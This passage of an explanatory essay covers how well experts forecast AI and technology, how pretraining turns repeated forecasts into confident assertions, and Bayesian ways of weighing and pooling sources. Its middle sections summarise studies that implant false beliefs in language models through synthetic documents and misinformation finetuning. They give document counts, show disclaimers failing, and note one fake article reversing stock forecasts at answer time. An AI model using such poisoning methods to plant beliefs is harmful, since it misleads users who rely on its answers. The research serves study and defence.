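If we score each result as an event that either happened or didn't, these figures give average Brier scores of 0.58 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Answering "50%" each time would have scored 0.25. But the four questions are not independent tests, since anyone who expected AI to progress slowly would get them all wrong.

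Forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

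The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A reader therefore can't correct experts' technology forecasts by always expecting more progress, or always expecting less.

### How much AI experts disagree

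Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured disagreement about AI among 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. On many questions the experts gave a range as well as a central forecast, and the researchers combined these into a single distribution for each question. Across the questions, 49% of the variance came from the experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% from their disagreement with each other.

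The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less, and another quarter said 30% or more. The combined distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance. A typical expert's own forecast therefore had a standard deviation of about √(0.53 × 22²), or 16 points. Someone who reported one such expert's forecast and doubts in full would still understate the combined spread by about a quarter.

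Disagreement among the experts was also greater for later dates, accounting for 35% of the variance in forecasts for the end of 2025 and 47% in those for 2030. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry or policy, so quoting "economists" or "AI researchers" as a group would hide most of the dispute.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed these seven problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one at the time of the survey. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less.

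On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers and one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. Euronews reported the announcement in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that no human-readable version exists. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

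The panel's organisers have detailed criteria for deciding when a question officially resolves, but AI met the plain wording of this one little more than a year after the survey, 14 years before the 2040 deadline. If an expert thought the chance of a solution was the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 would imply about a 7% chance by late 2026. A 30% forecast would imply about 3%, and an 81% forecast about 13%. These figures would be lower if the experts expected the chance to rise as AI improved. So the optimists on the panel would also have been surprised by the date.

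The panel was too cautious about programming as well. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a set of very hard coding problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant five correct answers, and a few lucky ones would have made a large difference. Still, the error was in the same direction as in 2022.

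### What makes a forecast more reliable

Overconfident experts may still forecast better than laypeople. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* compared the two groups' forecasts of infections and deaths by the end of the year. The experts gave ranges they expected to contain the outcome 75% of the time, but fewer than half of the outcomes did fall inside them. Laypeople were less accurate and more overconfident, even those who scored in the top quarter on a test of numeracy. Specialists and superforecasters also did far better than educated members of the public in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If a language model discounted experts because they are overconfident and relied on general opinion instead, it would usually do worse.

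Averaging several experts' forecasts helps more. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that, in the pandemic's first months, the average of experts' probabilities beat at least half of the individual experts on 36 of 44 questions. Taking the median forecast in the persuasion tournament raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. Averaging works best when experts err in different directions, so it could not have corrected the AI forecasts, where nearly everyone expected too little progress.

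Simple rules are a useful check on any expert's forecasts. Individual participants in the tournament did no better than rules predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters therefore need a good reason to depart from past frequencies or trends, though sometimes they have one. Predicting that AI's test scores would stay the same, for example, would have been even further off than the superforecasters' predictions.

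Forecasters can benefit from being accurate or from being believed. Prizes for accuracy, like those that Murphy and colleagues pay their panel, reward people for reporting what they think. People who are selling a product, or raising money for one, may be rewarded for bold predictions. Leaders of AI companies, who have an interest in rapid progress, predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel rejected this. AI has since improved faster at coding and mathematics than the median expert expected. This does not show that the company leaders are right about human-level AI, but their commercial interest, as with Google's figure for public sector savings, is only a reason to check the assumptions.

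A good record on events a few years away gives little guidance on whom to believe about the end of the century. In the persuasion tournament, participants who did well on the questions that have resolved were no more or less worried about catastrophes by 2100 than those who did badly. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

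## What does a model learn from text that states a forecast as fact?

Economists' confident forecasts fail often enough to be worth checking against what happened. The first and longest stage of a language model's training, which teaches it to predict text, includes no such check. An article gets the same weight whether its forecast failed or came true.

### How repetition becomes assertion

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software then calculates a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the next word is "will", the loss is 2.3 for a model that gave it a 10% chance and 0.1 for a model that gave it 90%. The software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. Training on an article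 that states that a recession "will" begin therefore makes the model a little more likely to write "will" in similar places.

Over many articles, these adjustments pull the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. Suppose 80% of articles say that a recession "will" begin within a year and 20% say that it "may". If the model gives "will" a probability of *q* and "may" the rest, its average loss is

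−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*).

The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the model gives "will" a probability of 80%. Suppose economists put the chance of a recession at 63%. A model that matched them by giving "will" a probability of 63% would have an average loss of 0.57, and further training would push that probability back towards 80%.

This loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so it rewards accurate probabilities of words. Whether a recession happens does not affect the loss, so a model could be perfectly calibrated about how journalists wrote in October 2022 and still be badly wrong about the economy. The wording can also become more uniform when the model writes an answer, because many systems favour the likeliest tokens. A system that always picked the likeliest one would write "will" every time, although a fifth of the articles said "may".

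Training uses the same loss function for "a recession will begin in 2023" and "a recession began in 2020", and the loss on either sentence doesn't depend on whether the recession happened. The model learns to tell the tenses apart because that helps it predict the surrounding text. Later articles can teach the model that no recession came, but only by making other words more likely.

Developers also tend to remove information that would help a model tell one kind of document from another. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers discard a document's source, author and date in standard training. In an example from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), a biography of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, and a meme with the words "Tim doesn't cook anymore" enter training as equivalent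 samples. The model can still pick up clues from the text itself, such as its style or a byline the developers left in.

### Experiments with implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on a claim does more than repeat it when a question closely matches the training text. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true, and a language model wrote news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents set in that world. In the main experiments, they trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

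They implanted 24 false claims, which they grouped into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Example of a false claim | Conflict with what the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the training text ends earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news reports, but not basic knowledge of the world |
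| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The researchers tested how closely an implanted claim behaves like genuine knowledge, a property they call belief depth. They first checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks. After training a model on the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment budget. They then challenged the claim by telling the model that its recent training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's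 internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

The models used most of the claims in related tasks and defended them in debate, though some of the egregious claims failed these tests. When the researchers put a claim in the model's instructions instead of its training, the model also used it in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Extra reasoning made little difference. Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-32B changed sides while thinking through an answer in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

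Claims about events after the knowledge cutoff are the most like forecasts, because nothing in the model's original training data contradicts them. They are also the hardest to interpret, because the model rated many of the false versions as plausible before any extra training. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false versions said that these had not happened. Finetuning had a clearer effect on how often the model answered. The original model declined about half of the open-ended questions on these events on the grounds that they came after its cutoff, but the finetuned models declined only about a fifth. If forecasts have the same effect, a model trained on many confident ones may be less likely to state that it has no information about the outcome.

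Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents, from 500 to 40,000. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief in the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff was high, at least on direct questions. Belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

A model can come to believe a claim without training on thousands of different documents. When the researchers kept the total amount of training the same, they could use far fewer documents, and repeat each one more often, without weakening belief in the more plausible claims. Models trained only on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they applied the claim much less in related tasks. Forecasts may work similarly. Hundreds of websites that reprint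 one Bloomberg report could teach a model to repeat the forecast, while columns and company reports that build on it could teach the model to reason from it.

False claims were easier to implant when the model had given them a higher probability before training. On most measures, that probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims. Contested forecasts should therefore be among the easiest claims to implant, since a prediction that divides informed experts is usually plausible.

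### Disclaimers and credible sources

Slocum and colleagues added a line at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily detected the warning and classified the documents as false, but training on the same documents still implanted the claims.

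One kind of warning did work. The researchers turned the documents into conversations, each with an instruction telling the model that the following claims were false but that it must pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of an ordinary document.

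These results suggest that adding a note such as "this article is out of date" to the top of an old forecast may do little to fix it. The note leaves every later sentence as it was, so the model still learns to predict "a recession will begin". Hedging the sentence itself, for example by changing it to "Bloomberg's model gave a recession a 100% chance", changes the words that the model learns to predict. That should work better, although the researchers did not test it.

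The apparent credibility of the sources made no clear difference either. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions in one version of their documents, attributed them to believable fictional ones in another, and removed every affiliation in a third. Belief was about the same in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the researchers could not tell which change was responsible. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly.

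An earlier paper, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), found that models can learn to trust some sources more than others. The researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Separate questions and answers described the person behind the alias, for example by saying that "xyz" was a queen. Each definition began with a tag, a random string of six characters. The researchers used one tag for definitions that agreed with the answers and another for those that didn't.

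The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. When they asked about these aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned more from that source, although nothing in the new text showed which source was right. The effect was small, but it was consistent across 20 repetitions and stronger in larger models.

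The effect also depended on how reliable the tags were. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad one only 5%, the tag mattered more than the evidence. The model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one. A new tag did better than the reliable one on questions that asked directly for the person's name, and this result remains unexplained.

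The two studies are compatible because they gave the models different reasons to trust a source. The tags had a perfect record, and using that record helped the model predict the answers in its training text. The famous names in the synthetic documents had no such record, so they could help only if the model had already learned that claims next to those names are usually true, even though hoaxes and satire use famous names too. The tags were also identical strings that always appeared in the same place, while the names were scattered through ordinary prose.

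The amount of repetition may also matter. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used one short definition for each alias. Slocum and colleagues tested credibility with their full set of documents, which may have been enough to implant most claims regardless of who appeared to make them. Testing credibility with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while belief is still forming, would help settle whether repetition matters.

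Learning which sources to trust may not help a model much with forecasts. A model can learn that a forecaster is unreliable only if its training text connects the forecasts with what happened, and an article reporting strong growth often won't mention who predicted a recession. A model might also trust a news agency's forecasts because the agency has an excellent record on past events. In the experiment with tags that were right 95% of the time, the model followed a source's general record even when the evidence on a particular claim was against it, which suggests how this trust might lead a model astray.

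### When a correct answer hides a bad decision

A model's answer to a question about a claim may not predict what the model does with the claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They compared these models with copies trained the same way on the true capitals.

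On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then tested the models in a game where a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about groups of four cities. False training raised the rate at which the program picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The increase was small partly because the program could correct one wrong answer in each game, but false training still raised the rate when the researchers removed that protection.

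False training also increased other errors. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the program picked the right capital 88.1% of the time after truthful training but only 61.7% after false training. Picking the false capital accounted for less than half of that drop. When some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program may choose a third city.

A model could also pass the direct test and still have changed. In a version with 500 statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But in those 15 cases, its average preference for the true capital had fallen to odds of roughly 54 to 46, from about 100 million to one. Checking only which answer came first would have missed this drop, even though those cases included 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital.

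These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose implanted claims readily affected related tasks. The training text may explain the difference. Tian and Rizoiu used short, repetitive statements, while Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents that discussed each claim from many angles, and that variety made the models apply the claims. A false statement about a capital city is also much less plausible than most of the synthetic claims.

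Training a model on the correct answer did not always correct the decisions that depended on it. In one set of runs, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true capitals with false ones and later trained the models on the true ones. The models then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program picked it in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. For models that had never trained on the false capitals, the same correction led the program to pick the true capital in 88.4% of games.

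The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones. In that case, the program picked the right capital in 82.7% of games after correction. Forecasts are probably similar, since training text usually contains some dissent. Further training that left out the affected countries did not help. The models gave the false city in 121 of 165 answers before this training and in 146 afterwards. New text on other subjects may therefore do little to displace a failed forecast.

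The researchers also tested real misinformation from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. The researchers trained Qwen3.5, another Alibaba model, on text that included 100 passages from the posts, which made up less than 2% of the total. Of the resulting models' 36 accounts of the fires, 15 mentioned arrests for arson, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183.

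In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu changed the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described "arrests for arson" led models to repeat the arson claim in 58% of responses. Passages with the wrong number but accurate wording about charges never led models to repeat the arson claim, though models repeated the wrong number in 42% of responses. A model trained on the recession headlines might likewise repeat the claim that a recession is coming without the 100% figure, and a check that looked only for the number would miss it.

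### From false facts to disputed forecasts

Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Tian and Rizoiu trained models on disputed forecasts. Implanted false facts are only a proxy for such forecasts. They are known to be false, so a test can count how often the model gets them wrong. Until a forecast is resolved, however, the best answer is a probability, and a model could be wrong by giving 95% where the evidence supports 63%. A test that has the model choose between two statements would not detect this error.

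The synthetic documents also all agreed, which strengthened belief, whereas real coverage of a forecast usually includes some dissent. The document counts don't apply directly to forecasts in the original training text either, because the researchers added the synthetic documents at the end of training, where they made up half of the documents. A forecast in the original text would be a tiny part of the total.

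Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of one model on the same forecast, stated as fact for some copies and given with its probability, source and date for others. They would also vary how many documents disagreed with the forecast. They could then ask each copy for a probability and give it decisions that depend on the forecast. They would need to invent the forecast or use one from after the model's training cutoff, so that the model could not already know the outcome. Some research has used real forecasting questions, but to study the effect of what a model reads while answering rather than during training. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), for example, reports that a single fake article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it.

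### Adding source addresses to training text

One possible remedy is to restore some of the source information that developers usually remove. Gao and colleagues put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. They calculated the loss only on the document, so the model learned to use the name but not to write it.

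A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% across ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model with ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach the same score. The addresses also gave users some control over the answers. On questions that required common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board.

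The method also worked when the researchers replaced the sites' addresses with meaningless codes, and they concluded that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source. The results therefore don't show that the model had learned which sites to believe. A model trained this way might write like a financial newspaper when given the newspaper's address, and state forecasts as confidently as the newspaper does.

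Fan and colleagues found that including web addresses sped up training, but including scores for a document's educational quality did not. The benefit in tests depended on how much text came before the question. With five worked examples before each question, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8%, and the model trained the ordinary way averaged 46.7%. With no examples, the difference was only 0.2 points. They also tried Gao and colleagues' method but did not reproduce its improvement in test scores.

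Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed why short questions might be a problem. They trained small models on artificial languages, with and without labels that revealed some or all of the grammatical rules behind each sentence. They then had the models complete sentences without labels. Given the first five tokens, models trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, compared with 7% for models trained with labels for three of the five levels of rules. Given 25 tokens, the models trained with labels did slightly better than those trained without them, at 88% compared with 82%. The models trained with labels seem to have relied on them instead of learning to work out the rules from a few words.

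This could matter in practice, because a question such as "Is a recession coming?" is only a few words long. But the harm depended on how much the labels revealed. With a label for only one level of rules, accuracy on five-token prompts was about the same as without labels. A website's name reveals much less about a document than a full set of grammatical rules does. For forecasts, the publication date might be more useful than the address, since it would help a model work out when "the next 12 months" ended. None of the three teams tested dates, or whether a model with source addresses would be more cautious about disputed forecasts.

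### Teaching a model when to hedge

Another remedy is to train on text that shows which claims are uncertain. Ordinary text does this unreliably, because writers hedge for many reasons. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, using a model trained only on Classical Chinese. The model's perplexity, which is higher for text it assigns a lower probability, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. It therefore had some internal signal that could have guided its hedging.

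The model's answers did not reflect that signal. It used expressions of uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of questions, but in only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Classical Chinese officials often began a confident reply with a polite formula such as "this foolish minister does not know". The model had learned to use such phrases where writers used them, often before a detailed answer.

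The researchers then tested seven English and Japanese models. The English models hedged in roughly 4% of answers, whether or not the question was familiar. The Japanese models, which had learned largely from Wikipedia and web pages, almost never hedged. Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges. That conclusion is too strong, because the eight models also differed in language and size. The Chinese result also comes from repeated measurements of a single model, and the researchers counted hedges by searching for keywords.

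All eight models were small, with at most 1.56 billion parameters, and none had the later training that teaches today's assistants to express doubt. Developers can use that training to reward calibrated answers. Still, the study suggests that a model trained on financial news that rarely hedges would learn to write about recessions in a confident tone, however uncertain the evidence.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes an attempt to make hedges more informative from the start. The training data, called SYNTH, consists of questions and answers that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The answers include written reasoning that uses special symbols to mark individual claims as certain or uncertain. For a fifth of the questions, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or hedge, so the model does not learn that every question has a confident answer.

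The researchers asked the finished models about people and topics from Wikipedia and checked each statement against the relevant article. They compared answers whose reasoning had mostly "certain" symbols with answers whose reasoning had mostly "uncertain" ones.

| Model size (parameters) | Statements supported, mostly "certain" | Statements supported, mostly "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
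| About 350 million | 35% | 25% |
| About 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion | 50% | 41% |

In all but the smallest model, the symbols gave some indication of accuracy. All four models also made fewer statements when they were uncertain. The largest declined to answer 67% of questions on topics outside its training data, compared with 20% on topics within it.

The symbols are far from calibrated probabilities, though. Even when the largest model's reasoning was mostly "certain", Wikipedia supported only half of its statements. Many of the rest could not be checked against the article, so they were not necessarily false. *It's All Training* also reports that removing the written reasoning from the training data lowered a 600-million-parameter model's score on a test of common misconceptions by 9.1 points. But the researchers removed all the reasoning, so the result does not show how much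 the symbols helped.

Developers could mark forecasts in a similar way, or rewrite them to include the source, date and range of expert opinion. Someone would first have to decide which forecasts experts dispute. If a language model made that decision, it could mark a disputed forecast as certain because many articles in its training text had stated it as fact.

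## How much should a source's word count, and how much do models let it count?

A hundred articles that state a forecast as fact may provide very little evidence for it. The amount depends on how reliable the writers are and whether they copied each other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, accounts for both.

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 30% chance is 0.30/0.70, or odds of about 0.43. When a source states a forecast as fact,

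new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the forecast is right ÷ chance of the statement if it is wrong).

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio, and it measures how reliable the source is. Suppose a website predicts a recession 90% of the time when one is coming and 60% of the time when one isn't. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If a reader thought the chance of a recession was 30%, one article from this website predicting a recession should raise the odds from 0.43 to 0.64, which is a probability of about 39%.

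Ten independent websites with the same record would each multiply the odds by 1.5, for a total factor of about 58, and raise the probability to about 96%. Ten copies of one website's article would leave it at 39%. "Independent" here means that once we know whether a recession is coming, one website's prediction doesn't make another's any more likely.

If the website published no prediction, that would be evidence too. This happens 10% of the time when a recession is coming and 40% of the time when one isn't, so it should lower a 30% chance of recession to about 10%. A language model will usually miss this evidence, because few writers publish an article to say they aren't predicting a recession.

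A confident tone is evidence only if it varies with accuracy. The economists in Campbell and Moore's study were right 23% of the time overall, but about two-thirds of the time when they were 100% confident. These figures imply that they claimed certainty nearly seven times as often when they were right as when they were wrong, so their certainty was evidence, though much weaker than they thought. But if an editor cuts "could" from every headline to save space, "will" appears as often in headlines that turn out wrong as in those that turn out right. The word then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader should ignore it.

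### How a layperson can choose between experts

Readers rarely know a source's likelihood ratio. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how laypeople can choose between two experts who contradict each other on a subject the laypeople don't understand. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Goldman pointed out that this rule doesn't help when experts disagree, because nobody can reasonably believe both. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

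Laypeople usually can't judge the arguments, but they may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Fluency is an even weaker sign in text from language models, which write smoothly about almost anything. Credentials show that other experts approved of someone's training, so their reliability depends on those experts' judgment.

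Goldman shows how interests can matter by citing a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion, a company-sponsored study that did not reach one would multiply the odds in the drug's favour by at most 1.11, while a non-profit's study could multiply them by up to 4.2. However, companies may mainly sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well, so the gap does not prove that they influenced the results.

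Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence of all. In his example, only an expert can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Economic forecasts also become much easier to check once their date has passed. Goldman added that jurors can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's record. A language model with web search could look up a forecaster's record, if someone has published it.

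*Experts* was an exploratory paper, and Goldman described his conclusion as mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether laypeople can reliably reach a better-justified view by assessing the experts.

### When agreement adds evidence

Goldman argues that counting the experts on each side, a common way to try to settle a dispute, can mislead. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as accurate as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence.

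Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose one expert has predicted a recession and a second now agrees. The second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

chance of agreeing if a recession is coming ÷ chance of agreeing if it isn't,

where both chances assume that the first expert has already predicted one. A blind follower always agrees, so the fraction is 1/1 and the odds stay the same. Someone who repeats 80% of the first expert's predictions, whether or not they are true, adds nothing either, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1.

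Many real cases fall between copying and independence. Suppose nine websites separately check the original article before repeating it, and each repeats 90% of correct predictions but only 80% of wrong ones. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the prediction is correct by 1.125. Together with the original article, the nine repetitions raise the probability from 30% to about 65%, compared with 39% for plain copies and 96% for independent reports.

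Other philosophers dispute Goldman's principle. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that it is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who rely on someone else may still use their own judgement in doing so. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains Lackey's objection with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checks the answer before copying it, or considers whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement does seem to support her answer.

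Barnett replies that the value of Chad's agreement depends on whether an observer could have predicted it in advance. If Chad never changes an answer after checking it, his agreement adds nothing. But suppose he would catch half of Beth's mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. If the question has two possible answers and Beth is right five times in six (83%), his agreement raises the probability that she is right to 91%. A student as good as Beth who worked alone and reached the same answer would raise it from 83% to 96%.

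On this view, people's judgments can be dependent even if the people have never met. Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, each right 90% of the time. One person judges a bird female from how it moves its head, while millions of people judge it male from how it struts. If nobody misapplies a method, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of one method.

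Many economists have similar training and use similar models and the same official statistics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. In October 2022, the many headlines based on Bloomberg's model amounted to a single forecast. The Wall Street Journal's survey of 66 economists provided more evidence than those headlines, but probably much less than 66 independent forecasts would have.

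### Combining experts' probabilities

When experts give probabilities, a reader can pool them, or combine them into one. If three experts put the chance of a recession at 10%, 30% and 80%, their linear average is 40%.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The experts' odds are 0.11, 0.43 and 4. Their product is 0.19, and the cube root of that is 0.58, which is a probability of about 37%. Some forecasters then extremize the pooled odds by raising them to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability further from 50%. A power of 1.5 gives 30%.

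If the experts started from the same probability, π, and then each found independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. For *n* experts,

pooled odds = product of the experts' odds × ((1 − π)/π)^(*n* − 1).

The correction at the end is necessary because each expert's odds already include the starting probability, so multiplying the odds of *n* experts counts it *n* times. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) expresses the same principle in logarithms, so the experts' contributions add instead of multiplying.

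| Method | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Linear average | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 37% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 30% |
| Independent evidence, experts started from 50% | 16% |
| Independent evidence, experts started from 30% | 51% |
| Independent evidence, experts started from 15% | 86% |

The same three forecasts can therefore justify anything from 16% to 86%, depending on where the experts started. The 86%, though higher than any of the forecasts, follows if the experts started from 15%, roughly the long-run chance of a recession in any year. From that starting point, a forecast of 10% reflects only slight evidence against a recession, while a forecast of 80% reflects very strong evidence for one, since it multiplies the starting odds by almost 23. Extremizing moves the answer the wrong way in this case because it treats 50% as the neutral point.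 *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) recommends that any pooling method take the starting probability into account.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. A linear average is correct when exactly one of several possibilities applies and nobody knows which. If a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance for the one in Massachusetts, and the speaker is equally likely to mean either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. The same reasoning justified averaging Bloomberg's 100% with Goldman Sachs's 35%.

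Averaging forecasts fails when experts have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An expert who sees it land heads once should give a two-thirds chance of heads next time. If two experts saw that same flip, two-thirds is still right. If they saw different flips and both landed heads, the right answer is three-quarters, but the linear average and the geometric mean both stay at two-thirds. Multiplying the odds would give four-fifths, which is too high because all three flips depend on the coin's unknown bias, so the first two are not fully independent evidence about the next one.

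The geometric mean of the odds is correct when experts repeat the same evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that it is also correct when two experts start from 50%, have independent evidence and overstate their odds in a particular way, reporting 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1. Baccelli and Stewart (2020) show in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that when experts share a starting probability, geometric pooling can agree with Bayes' rule in nontrivial cases, whereas linear pooling cannot under standard assumptions.

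A single extreme forecast can dominate a geometric mean of odds. At least one economist in the Journal's October 2022 survey answered 100%, which means infinite odds. The survey's linear average was 63%, but its geometric mean would have been 100% unless somebody had answered 0%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, illustrates another flaw with an example of three experts and three possible outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to only 97.5%. A linear average gives each outcome a third.

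A single extreme forecast can also badly distort a linear average. In a comment on the essay, a reader imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at one in 10. The linear average is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of the odds is about one in 20 million. Another reader replied that the tenth person might know something the others don't, which no one could tell from the numbers alone.

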